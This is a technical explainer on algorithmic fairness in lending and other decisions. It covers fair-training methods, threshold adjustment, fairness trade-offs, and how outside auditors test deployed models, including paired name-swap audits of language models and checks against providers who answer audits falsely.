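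The result is a randomised classifier. For each applicant, the lender draws one model from the mixture and uses its decision. If one model approves 38 percent of group B and another approves 54 percent, drawing the second model 75 percent of the time gives the group an expected approval rate of 50 percent. Mixing can achieve a better balance of accuracy and fairness than any single model, but two identical applicants may receive different decisions. A refused applicant might also succeed by applying again, unless the lender fixes the draw for each person.

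A lender that finds a mixture of models unacceptable can use grid search, which tries many penalty weights for violating the fairness measure and keeps one model. With two groups, it has to vary one weight for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, these rise to three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too much computation to be practical. On new data, the single models performed almost as well as the mixtures.

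The finished model doesn't need to be told which group anyone belongs to, but without that information it can favour group B only through characteristics that are more common in that group. If training penalises approvals in group B less, the algorithm can reduce its total penalty by favouring postcodes where many of the group's members live. People from group A in those postcodes benefit too, while members of group B elsewhere may not. Separate approval thresholds for each group would target group B more precisely, but they would make the different treatment explicit.

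Later work has adapted the method to other models. Retraining a large neural network every time the penalties for unfairness change would take too long, so *FairALM* (Lokhande, Akash and colleagues, 2020) updates the network and the penalties together in small steps. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two possible outcomes. Cryptographic methods can let a lender train a model under a fairness constraint without seeing which group anyone belongs to.

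### Adjusting the thresholds

Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to choose thresholds for the model's scores. Using past cases with known scores, groups and outcomes, the developer calculates each group's true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the group's ROC curve. A low threshold approves nearly everyone and gives a point near (1, 1), while a high one gives a point near (0, 0).

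To meet equal opportunity, the developer picks a true positive rate and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. The developer repeats this for other rates and keeps the pair of thresholds with the lowest total loss from mistakes, so each applicant still faces a fixed threshold.

Equalised odds is harder to meet because both rates must match, so the groups must share a point on the plot. Their curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. In one group, the lender might refuse everyone below 0.45, approve everyone above 0.60 and flip a weighted coin for those in between. The group's rates then fall between those of the two thresholds, at a point below its curve. The best point both groups can reach depends on the group for which the score predicts worse.

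Suppose an earlier version of the lender's model predicted better for group A. In that group, it approved 270 of the 300 people who would repay and 60 of the 300 who would not. In group B it approved 96 of 120 and 56 of 280, as the current model does. The false positive rates were both 20 percent, but the true positive rates were 90 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B. If the lender had only these yes/no decisions, it could make both rates equal across the groups by refusing, at random, about 38 of the 330 people approved in group A and approving about 8 of the 270 refused. On average, it would then approve 240 people in group A who would repay and 60 who would not, as the current model does. Thirty fewer creditworthy people in group A would get loans, and group B's decisions would not change.

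Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on what such corrections can establish. In one of their scenarios, the most accurate score uses a feature that merely reveals a person's group, such as the language spoken at home. In another, it uses only wealth, which directly determines repayment but differs between groups. The two scenarios can produce identical statistics for group, score and outcome. The same threshold correction would remove profiling in the first case and compensate for unequal wealth in the second, and the lender can't determine from the statistics which effect the correction has.

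### What demographic parity would take

To match group A's 50 percent approval rate, the lender would have to approve 200 people in group B instead of 152.

Only 24 of the people the model refused in group B would repay. Even if the lender approved all of them, the other 24 new approvals would go to people who would default. The false positive rate would rise from 56 of 280 (20 percent) to 80 of 280 (28.6 percent), and the true positive rate from 80 to 100 percent. Both rates would then differ from group A's, so the model would no longer satisfy equalised odds.

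A real score would do worse than this. If the lender picked the 48 at random from the 248 people it had refused, about 5 would repay and 43 would default, giving a false positive rate of 35.5 percent. A useful score should give a rate between 28.6 and 35.5 percent. No training method can get the rate below 28.6 percent, because any 200 approvals in group B must include at least 80 people who would not repay.

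The lender could instead equalise the rates at 38 percent by cutting group A's approvals from 300 to 228. Or it could keep the total at 452 and approve about 271 people in group A and 181 in group B. All of these options satisfy demographic parity, so the choice depends on what else the lender puts into the objective.

### Which method works best

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighting, relabelling and threshold adjustment on four datasets with between 7,918 and 60,420 people, using a quarter of each for testing. Almost every approach greatly reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on Dutch census data. Threshold adjustment left no statistically detectable disparity, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions method at a similar level of fairness.

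*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also considers in-processing typically the best at balancing accuracy and fairness. The largest test, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), found evidence against this across more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks from six datasets. In every case, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model could achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. Earlier comparisons often used base models of different accuracy for different methods, or compared results at different levels of disparity.

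This makes threshold adjustment a strong benchmark for equalised odds. A vendor selling a complicated fair-training method should be able to show that it beats an accurate ordinary model with adjusted thresholds. But the finding doesn't settle which method to use when a lender can't lawfully consider group membership in each decision, and it covers error rates, not every fairness measure.

### Why a constraint met in training can fail in use

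Fairness achieved in training is most likely to fail on new people when their group is small. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the possible violation on new people typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in the group, so halving the violation takes four times as many examples. If a group has only 40 past borrowers, chance alone can move its approval rate by about 15 percentage points either way. The algorithm can add to this error by finding a model that happens to look fair on those 40 people, which causes the overfitting that Laakom and colleagues measured. *FIFA* (2022) combines the reductions method with a training loss designed for imbalanced data and reports better fairness on new cases.

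Even a perfectly trained model can stop meeting a fairness measure when the population changes. For example, the best possible model with demographic parity approves everyone in group B who would repay and 28.6 percent of those who would not. Suppose a local employer closes and the share of group B that would repay falls from 30 to 20 percent. The model still approves the same percentage of those who would repay and of those who would not, but group B's overall approval rate falls from 50 to 43 percent, so the groups' approval rates are no longer equal.

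People can also reopen a gap when they overrule the model. Suppose the model recommends approving 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 200 of 400 in group B. A test of the model alone would show equal approval rates. If loan officers then reject 5 percent of the recommended applicants in group A and 25 percent in group B, the final approval rates are 47.5 and 37.5 percent, and the impact ratio is 0.79.

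*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), a study of tax audits, found that a limited budget can have the same effect. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had been auditing some low-income taxpayers more often than most richer ones, although random audits showed that misreporting rises with income. The researchers trained models on about 71,900 randomly audited returns from 2010 to 2014 to predict the probability that a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200. They selected the 0.644 percent of taxpayers with the highest probabilities, matching the average audit rate at the time. They then used the reductions method to constrain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, across ten income bands.

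| Model | Estimated annual revenue | Audits that found no significant understatement |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Demographic parity | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Equalised odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Audit rate may not fall as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
| No constraint, but predicts the amount understated | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

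Imposing equalised odds cut revenue by more than four-fifths, and the constrained models did not achieve the equality they were trained for. The model trained for demographic parity, for example, still led to different audit rates across income bands. This is because the method constrains yes/no predictions for all taxpayers, but the IRS can audit only the few ranked highest. A lender with money for only 100 loans would have the same problem if it trained a model to approve the same share of each group and then lent to the 100 highest scorers.

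Changing what the model predicted did more than any fairness constraint. When it predicted the dollar amount of an error instead of its probability, audits shifted towards high earners and revenue more than tripled, but nearly a quarter of audits found no significant understatement. Income is not a protected attribute, and these are simulations on past returns, so the losses may differ in size in lending. But a lender should check that its model predicts the right outcome before adding a constraint, and should measure fairness on the final decisions.

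### Releasing a model only if it passes a safety test

Ordinary fair training always returns a model, even when there is too little evidence that it is fair. Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that can decline to return one. They call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines unfair behaviour with a formula and sets δ, the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit. A typical version then works in four steps:

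1. It splits the data at random and sets one part aside.
2. It uses the other part to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass the test.
3. It measures the model's unfairness on the part set aside and adds a margin for chance, which gives an upper limit at confidence 1 − δ.
4. It returns the model if the upper limit is within the tolerance. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the lender wants 95 percent confidence that the gap in approval rates is at most five percentage points. If it sets aside 1,000 loans, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, the margin for chance can be about 6.3 points, so even a model with no measured gap could fail. With 10,000 loans in the same proportions, the margin is about 2 points, so a model with a measured gap of up to 3 points would pass.

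Those margins rely on a normal approximation. A stricter method, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to each group separately, avoids the approximation but gives a margin of 4.3 points for the 10,000 loans. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) reports the same trade-off and favours approximate versions, whose failure probability is only roughly δ, because strict versions tend to need too much data to be practical.

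UMass' *AI Safety*, the research team's own summary, describes a test on data from 43,303 students. Three standard algorithms predicted university grades from entrance exam scores. The algorithms' average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to women's disadvantage. The team's own algorithms had to keep the difference within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and they did so without ever returning "No Solution Found". In a second test, the team tried to enforce five fairness measures one at a time, and every competing algorithm behaved very unfairly on at least one of them.

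The guarantee assumes that the cases set aside are independent and come from the same population as the people the model will judge. It therefore doesn't cover changes caused by a recession or a new advertising campaign, or decisions in which loan officers overrule the model. It also assumes that the recorded groups and outcomes are correct. If the lender has repayment data only for people it approved in the past, the test provides little evidence about the people the lender refused.

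Passing the test is weaker evidence of fairness if the lender keeps testing models until one passes. If it tests 20 unfair models, each on fresh data and with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Reusing the same data is also risky, because the lender can learn from each failure how to fit the test. An outsider who sees only the passing result needs to know how many attempts came before it.

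### Making some people worse off

A fairness measure that compares groups can improve when the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. In the earlier version of the lender's model, equalised odds denied loans to 30 creditworthy people in group A without giving any more to group B. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) raises the same objection to fairness metrics that Meta can meet by showing opportunities to fewer people.

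The levelling-down objection doesn't apply to every loss. If the lender can make only 452 loans, equalizing approval rates moves about 29 of them from group A to group B. People in group A may dispute that transfer, but people in group B gain from it. Levelling down is hardest to defend when the lender could approve more people but chooses to refuse some instead.

A model can satisfy an equality measure by doing worse for the better-off group. To prevent this, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a minimum for each group. In the lending example, the lender could require a true positive rate of at least 90 percent in both groups. It would still approve 270 creditworthy borrowers in group A, and would have to approve at least 108 of the 120 in group B instead of 96. It would probably also approve more people in group B who default, which would hurt both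 the lender and those borrowers. If the lender can't afford the losses, training will find no acceptable model, which at least makes the conflict between the requirement and the lender's finances visible.

A developer can also change the measure. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) combines the difference between groups with the absolute performance of the worst-off group, so a model can't improve its result just by harming everyone. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each part. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), comparing the share of each group that is above some minimum standard doesn't solve the problem by itself, because enforcing equality could lower that share in every group.

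Another reply is that unequal rates are a useful warning sign even if equality isn't the goal. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* describes group measures as a way to check for structural injustice. On this view, a ten-point gap in true positive rates is a reason to find out why the model predicts worse for group B rather than to make its predictions worse for group A.

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds on the grounds that it gives the lender an incentive to improve its data. Under this constraint, poor predictions for one group limit the lender's profit from all groups. The lender can recover the lost profit by collecting better data on group B, which it had less reason to do when poor predictions harmed only group B. This is plausible if better data exist and the lender can afford them. Until the lender acts, the 30 people in group A remain without loans, so the argument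 is stronger if the constraint comes with a floor and a deadline.

### Why general-purpose language models fit poorly

All these methods need a defined decision, a favourable outcome and a group for each person. A general-purpose language model has none of these when its provider trains it. One user may ask it to summarise a loan application, another to write a job reference and a third to explain a tax form. The provider therefore has no single selection rate to equalise, and most requests don't include the person's group. A model could recommend equal shares of two groups for interview and still write less warm references for one of them.

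The provider of a language model can train it to avoid stereotypes, but can't promise that it will meet the lender's fairness tolerance in a use the provider hasn't seen. If the lender uses the model to approve or refuse applications, it can test the decisions by group and adjust them, as with any other score. But even rewording the prompt could change the approval rates.

For data in tables, such as loan records, a conventional model is usually easier to make fair than a language model. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared the leading fairness methods for both on real datasets and found that those for conventional models consistently did better. Methods for language models mostly change the wording of the prompt or the examples in it, and neither change sets a limit on disparity.

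### Records that let others check the claim

A lender that says only "we trained the model to be fair" gives an outsider almost nothing to test. *BiMi Sheets* proposes a standard information sheet for each bias mitigation method, covering its version, where in the machine learning pipeline it acts, which learning algorithms it works with and which kind of fairness it targets. The lender also needs records of how it used the method.

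| What the lender should record | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The fairness measure, groups, favourable outcome and tolerance, with the date it set them | Confirm that the lender did not choose them after seeing the results |
| The source of the data and group labels, their known error rates, and any weights or changed labels | Judge whether the records support the claim, and repeat the changes |
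| The code, software versions, random seeds and settings, including what ε limits | Train the model again and compare the results |
| Every model in a randomised classifier with its probability, and the draw for each applicant | Reproduce an individual decision |
| Every model the lender tested, including failures and results of "No Solution Found" | See whether it kept trying until one passed |
| Counts of decisions and known outcomes by group on data not used in training | Recalculate the measure and its margin of error |
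| The thresholds, budget limits and human changes to the model's recommendations | Compare the model's output with the final decisions |
| A digital fingerprint of the released model file | Confirm that the tested model is the one in use |

For the current model, the most useful record is the table of 1,000 applicants by group, decision and outcome, with a note on how the lender estimated repayment for those it refused. A checker can use it to calculate the 0.76 impact ratio and the equal error rates. The lender should let an outsider check the table's totals against the original records before it deletes the data on applicants' ethnic origins.

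## Testing a deployed model from outside

Training records show how the lender built its model, but an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how it treats groups A and B. How much the result proves depends on what the auditor is allowed to see, how many cases the audit set contains and whether the tested model is the one the lender uses.

### The steps of an outside test

1. The auditor and the lender define the system: the model version, the approval threshold and any later step, such as a loan officer's review, that can change the decision.
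2. They fix the fairness measure, the groups, the favourable outcome and the tolerance before anyone sees a result.
3. They agree what the auditor may send, what comes back and how many queries the auditor may make.
4. The auditor, not the lender, draws the audit set. If the result is to describe the lender's applicants, the set has to be a random sample of real applications, or one that the auditor can reweight to match them.
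5. The auditor submits the cases and stores each response with its date and model version.
6. The auditor calculates the measure and its margin of error.
7. The auditor decides whether the results show a violation, show compliance or settle neither.
8. The auditor reports the version, dates, number of cases, missing data and result, along with every other test tried.

The result of the audit can depend on which fairness measure was chosen in step 2. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports on a model trained for demographic parity on a standard income dataset. The model selected men and women at rates only 0.4 percentage points apart, but its true positive rates for the two groups differed by 32 points.

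### What each level of access can show

Auditors may receive anything from a list of past decisions to the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares several kinds of access and concludes that auditors need at least black-box access. They can't determine a model's behaviour from its training data, training code or a description of its architecture, because the same data or design can produce models that differ in fairness. Black-box access lets them test the specific model the lender built by submitting inputs and observing the outputs.

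| What the auditor has | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logs, without queries | The impact ratio of past decisions, including changes by loan officers | How the model would treat other applicants, and whether the log is complete |
| Labels only (approve or refuse) for chosen cases | The gap between groups on the audit set, and whether a changed name changes a decision | Why the model treats the groups differently |
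| Scores for chosen cases | The effect of moving the threshold, and calibration if the outcomes are known | Why the scores differ |
| Parameters | Exact reproduction of decisions and, for some models, proof that no violation exists in a stated domain | How the lender chose the data and the model |
| Training data and procedure, without the model | Whether one group is scarce in the data, and what the developers optimised | How the finished model behaves |

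Scores can mislead an auditor who treats a group's average score as its approval rate. If everyone in group A scored 0.51 and everyone in group B scored 0.49, the average scores would be almost equal. With a threshold of 0.50, the lender would approve all of group A and none of group B.

Information about training is most useful for finding out why a disparity arose and whether the developer took care. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed Facebook to justify that choice or drop it. They also note that much of US law considers intent, which an auditor can't determine from inputs and outputs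 alone.

The case for black-box access as the minimum is partly practical. An auditor can query a model without seeing its code or parameters, and can repeat the same test after the company changes the model's architecture. In experiments with honest developers, Goyal and colleagues also found that extra queries can be more useful than access to the model's internals.

### How many cases an audit needs

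The lender's 1,000 applicants are only a sample of the people it will judge, so their impact ratio of 0.76 has a margin of error. Because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, auditors usually work out the margin on its logarithm. With approval rates p and group sizes n, the standard error is

SE = √[(1 − p(A))/(n(A) × p(A)) + (1 − p(B))/(n(B) × p(B))]

= √[0.50/300 + 0.62/152] = 0.076.

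The 95 percent interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.76 × e^(−1.96 × 0.076) to 0.76 × e^(1.96 × 0.076), or from about 0.66 to 0.88. This includes 0.8, so the data don't show that the ratio is below four-fifths. They do show that the lender approves the groups at different rates, since the interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 6 to 18 points and excludes zero.

To separate 0.76 from 0.8, the auditor has to shrink the margin on the logarithm from 0.149 to 0.051, the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the auditor needs roughly 8,400 cases in the same proportions. That is enough only if the measured ratio is 0.76 or lower. If the true ratio is 0.76, about half of all audits of that size would measure a higher ratio and be inconclusive. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of a clear result needs about 17,000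 cases.

Large disparities take far fewer cases to establish. If the lender approved 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, about 350 cases would be enough to distinguish the ratio of their approval rates, 0.6, from 0.8.

The number of cases needed also depends on the mix of groups. At the lender's actual approval rates, the auditor would need about 25,000 cases instead of 8,400 if only a tenth of them came from group B. With equal numbers from each group, about 7,700 would be enough. An auditor who can choose the sample should therefore oversample a small group.

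All these margins cover chance alone, not wrong group labels or refused applicants missing from the lender's files.

### When finding no violation proves little

An auditor who tested the 1,000 applicants could truthfully report finding no statistically significant breach of the four-fifths rule, but an auditor who tested only ten could probably say the same. An auditor can certify a violation only if the whole confidence interval lies below 0.8, and compliance only if the whole interval lies at or above 0.8. The lender's interval spans 0.8, so the auditor can't certify either.

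Whether the lender passes depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test, the null hypothesis, to a legal presumption. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor has to prove a violation, and the lender passes with a ratio of 0.76. If the law presumes a violation, the lender has to prove compliance and fails on the same data. When "no violation found" counts as a pass, a lender with an unfair model is also more likely to pass if the auditor tests fewer cases.

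The problem remains even when the measured gap is zero. The lender's true positive rate is 80 percent in both groups, but only 420 of its 1,000 applicants would repay, so the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 8.5 percentage points. If the tolerance is five points, the auditor can't certify that the model meets it. Certifying that would take about 2,900 applicants in the same proportions, assuming that the measured gap stayed at zero and that the auditor knew which refused applicants would have repaid.

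A tolerance-based test checks whether a gap exceeds an accepted limit set in advance, while many older tests check only whether the gap is exactly zero. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) use different tolerance-based tests for two purposes.

Their certification test is for formal findings. It compares how well the data fit the best explanation within the tolerance and the best explanation without that limit. If the first fit is much worse, the auditor declares a violation. The test sets its standard of evidence for a model exactly at the limit, where a false declaration is most likely. With enough data, such a model has a 5 percent chance of being falsely declared in violation, and a model well inside the limit has almost none.

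Tang and colleagues' screening tests are meant to give early warnings, so they accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. One simulation divided 1,000 observations among 26 subgroups, half of which exceeded the limit by a quarter of a standard deviation. The more sensitive screening test found 58 percent of the violations, compared with 19 percent for the certification test, but about 16 percent of its flags were false, compared with 4 percent for the certification test. When every subgroup was exactly at the limit, the screening test raised at least one false alarm in 90 percent of audits. An alert from such a test therefore justifies collecting more data but doesn't establish that the company violated the limit.

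Whether the method certifies a fairness violation in COMPAS depends heavily on the tolerance. Among 2,174 defendants whom the tool labelled high-risk, a larger share of Black than of white defendants reoffended. Tang and colleagues estimate with 90 percent confidence that the difference is at least 2.51 percentage points, which is enough to certify a violation if the tolerance is one point but not if it is three. The calculation treats the reoffending rate of white defendants as known, although it is estimated from the same dataset, so the true lower limit is probably smaller.

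### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A fixed sample wastes queries when a model is very unfair. In a sequential test, the auditor reviews the evidence after each query and stops once it is strong enough. The version from Pitsiorlas and colleagues calculates

LR = (highest likelihood of the data if the gap exceeds the tolerance) / (highest likelihood if it does not).

The auditor declares a violation if the likelihood ratio (LR) reaches 16 and compliance if it falls to 0.21. If neither happens before the queries run out, the result is inconclusive.

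Suppose the lender's tolerance is a five-point gap in approval rates. After the 1,000 applicants, with a measured gap of 12 points, LR is about 11, so the auditor would continue testing. An ordinary 95 percent interval for the gap would already exclude five points, but barely. Sequential tests require stronger evidence because each extra check is another chance of finding a false violation. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary interval after each batch, and stops as soon as it excludes the limit, will wrongly accuse fair models more often than the stated 5 percent.

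Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that predict income, with sex as the protected attribute, a tolerance of five points and at most 4,000 queries. They ran each test 20 times. The table shows results for four combinations of dataset and measure when the auditor saw only labels. The remaining runs were inconclusive.

| Dataset and measure | Actual gap | Average number of queries | Runs with the right verdict |
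|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% |
| California census survey, selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% |
| California census survey, true positive rates | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% |
| Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% |

The method saved most of the queries when the violation was large, but it often reached no verdict when the gap was close to the tolerance. Wrong verdicts were rare, although one fair model failed the test in two of its 20 runs. Tests that used the full budget were right at least 95 percent of the time. The comparison is uneven in the last row, where the full-budget test could not have been wrong because it covered all 3,362 eligible cases, the same cases that defined the right answer.

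In some tests, auditors needed fewer queries when they could see the model's scores. With the 9.2-point gap, the average fell from 2,349 queries to 708 when the auditor saw raw scores, before they were converted into probabilities. But that test measured a gap in average raw scores rather than in decisions. When the test compared true positive rates in the California data, auditors with raw scores usually could not reach a verdict, while those with labels usually accepted the model.

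The limits of 16 and 0.21 come from a classical test for simpler problems, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that these limits guarantee particular error rates here. An auditor whose verdict could lead to a fine would need a sequential method with a proven error rate.

### Choosing informative queries

An auditor who tests a model on random cases needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate a gap between groups to within ε. Estimating the gap to within one percentage point therefore takes about 25 times as many queries as estimating it to within five. An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers can sometimes need far fewer.

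Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off. The auditor tries an income in the middle of the possible range, then the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and so on. After ten queries, the auditor knows the cut-off to within about a thousandth of the range. If the auditor also knows the incomes in each group, they can then calculate both approval rates.

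*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) began the formal study of this approach. The auditor starts with every model of a known type, such as all linear classifiers, and discards those whose outputs differ from the deployed model's answers to queries. For each remaining model, the auditor can calculate the gap between groups on unlabelled data. The auditor chooses each query to minimize the number of further queries needed in the worst case. Once the largest and smallest remaining gaps are within 2ε of each other, the auditor reports their midpoint, which is at most ε from the true gap.

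For linear models with few inputs and well-behaved data, the number of queries can grow with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². Moving from five-point to one-point accuracy would then take about 50% more queries, instead of 25 times as many. The best strategy takes too long to compute in practice, but Yan and Zhang also give a randomised version that needs nearly as few queries.

The auditor still has to know the type of model and may learn a trade secret while narrowing down the possible models. Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to avoid this in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Each query contains one person from every group, and the auditor learns only who received the better decision or whether there was a tie. The auditor keeps a set of possible rules for these comparisons and queries only the combinations of people on which the rules disagree.

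Tests of the method used COMPAS, German credit records with four groups, and student data. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally smaller than that of random sampling or reconstructing the whole model, though reconstruction could reach almost zero error when it found the exact model among a limited list of candidates. The method also showed where disparities were largest. In COMPAS, the estimated disparities were larger for defendants who were not white and had several earlier arrests.

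These savings depend on assumptions about the model that an outsider often can't confirm. An auditor who knows nothing about the lender's model is safer with a random sample, whose margin of error holds for any type of model. Hand-picked queries also don't represent the applicants, so an auditor can't calculate an impact ratio directly from them.

### Tests that change only a name

A gap in approval rates doesn't show whether the model reacts to group membership itself or to differences in income and credit history. To find out, an auditor can run a paired test, submitting the same application twice and changing only a signal of the group, such as the applicant's name. Social scientists call this a correspondence experiment and have used it for at least fifty years to study discrimination by people.

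Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the auditor submits each of 1,000 loan applications twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B. If 30 succeed only with the first name and 10 only with the second, the difference is two percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.2 points. With two separate samples of 1,000, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and the auditor could easily miss the effect.

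In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran such a test on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They gave a language model the job requirements, each applicant's CV and a transcript of the video interview, and asked it to rate the applicant from 1 to 5.

They first calculated ordinary impact ratios for the real applicants, using scores from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If the school had hired only people who scored 5, women would have been hired at a higher rate than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants at a higher rate than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants had the higher rate, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups were nearly equal. The margins of error were wide, and the ratios could not be used to separate bias from differences in qualifications.

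Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They changed names, pronouns and other signals but not the qualifications. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the versions with women's names received moderately higher ratings than those with men's. Asian, Black and Hispanic versions generally received moderately higher ratings than white ones, though the differences were smaller for Mistral's models.

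As a check, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time in most cases. Results on GPT-3.5 were similar when they reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, supplied only the CV, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

Those models are now several generations old, and other studies from the same period found disparities in the opposite direction, so the results are weak evidence of which groups a current model would favour. They do show that an employer has to test its own model on its own task.

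Newer models still react to group signals in other settings. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views, and choose between two actions in the same everyday situation. They found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In 20 situations that offered a choice between formal and informal communication, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for white, Black and Asian characters.

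Alexander and colleagues searched for disparities and rewrote situations that didn't produce one, so the number 506 doesn't estimate how common such bias is. Their characters differed in background and personality as well as group. The study isn't a hiring test in design or subject, but an employer can't assume that newer models ignore such signals.

A model can pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group through other data, such as postcodes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed. An auditor should report both a paired test and the comparison of approval rates, since each can detect a problem the other misses.

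### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Companies can behave differently when they know they are being tested. Differences between a system's behaviour under test and in ordinary use can also arise by accident or in the normal course of business. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of the platform's effect on political polarisation in 2020.

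The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to keep the audit set secret until the lender has produced its answers. Where the law allows, the auditor can also submit cases at irregular times through the channel that ordinary customers use.

If the company has to receive the cases in advance, the auditor can hide which ones it will use. In the procedure from Godinot and colleagues, the auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company runs its model on all of them and records the answers in a fixed database. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random sample by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing to the database's holder which entry was read. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Reading one answer from a one-gibibyte database took about 0.12 seconds, excluding preparation.

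The auditor also needs check cases, for which the model's real answer is already known from an independent source. For the lender, these could be applications from people who have agreed to share their decision letters. If a fraction f of the lender's answers differ from its real decisions, the chance that k randomly placed check cases reveal at least one difference is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5 percent of answers are wrong, 10 check cases will expose at least one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and 50 will do so 92 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the lender can't recognise the check cases.

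Hiding the audit set makes these checks more effective. In simulations on COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute and 50 check cases, Godinot and colleagues estimated that hiding the set raised the chance of detecting false answers from 68 to 90 percent. With five check cases, the chance rose only from 11 to 21 percent. On a set of social media posts in which the smallest group made up 8 percent of cases and the gap was small, the chance was below 3 percent even with 50 check cases. The candidate set also has to resemble the people the company actually judges.

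Sometimes the auditor knows true outcomes but not the model's decisions. For example, a regulator might have repayment records from another source. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the company's answers with such data and investigating if the error rate is implausibly high. They prove that the check offers no protection if the company knows the auditor's data, so a public dataset isn't enough. The check also assumes that an honest model predicts well on that data. If the auditor sets the acceptable error rate too low, an honest but inaccurate model will look dishonest.

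Another defence against false answers is to ask about several similar cases and keep the most common answer, as one version of Ajarra and Basu's method does. In one simulation on COMPAS data, where each answer had up to a 40 percent chance of being false, the average error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. This works only if similar applicants normally get the same decision and false answers remain a minority.

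A mismatch between the lender's real decision and the model's test result doesn't prove deceit, because a loan officer may have overruled the model or the applicant's credit file may have changed in between. The auditor should ask for the exact inputs, threshold and model version behind the original decision before drawing a conclusion. A cryptographic commitment can tie the lender to one model file, but only a comparison with real decisions can show that the lender uses that file.

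### Testing again after an update

Yan and Zhang show that an auditor who tests a random sample may learn little about the next version of a model. If the auditor has tested the model on half the people in a group and the model can treat the rest in any way, an update could leave every tested decision unchanged and still move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

They therefore also design sets of queries that limit such changes. If a new model is of the same type and gives the same answers to those queries, its gap is guaranteed to stay within ε of the audited figure. The lender could then show that an update is safe by rerunning the old queries.

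That condition may be too strict to be useful. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) argues that it forces the new model to be almost the same as the old one, which prevents worthwhile improvements. In the paper's alternative, the company tells the auditor which type of model it plans to adopt. The auditor then looks for models of that type with the same gap in selection rates as the current model, even if they decide individual cases differently.

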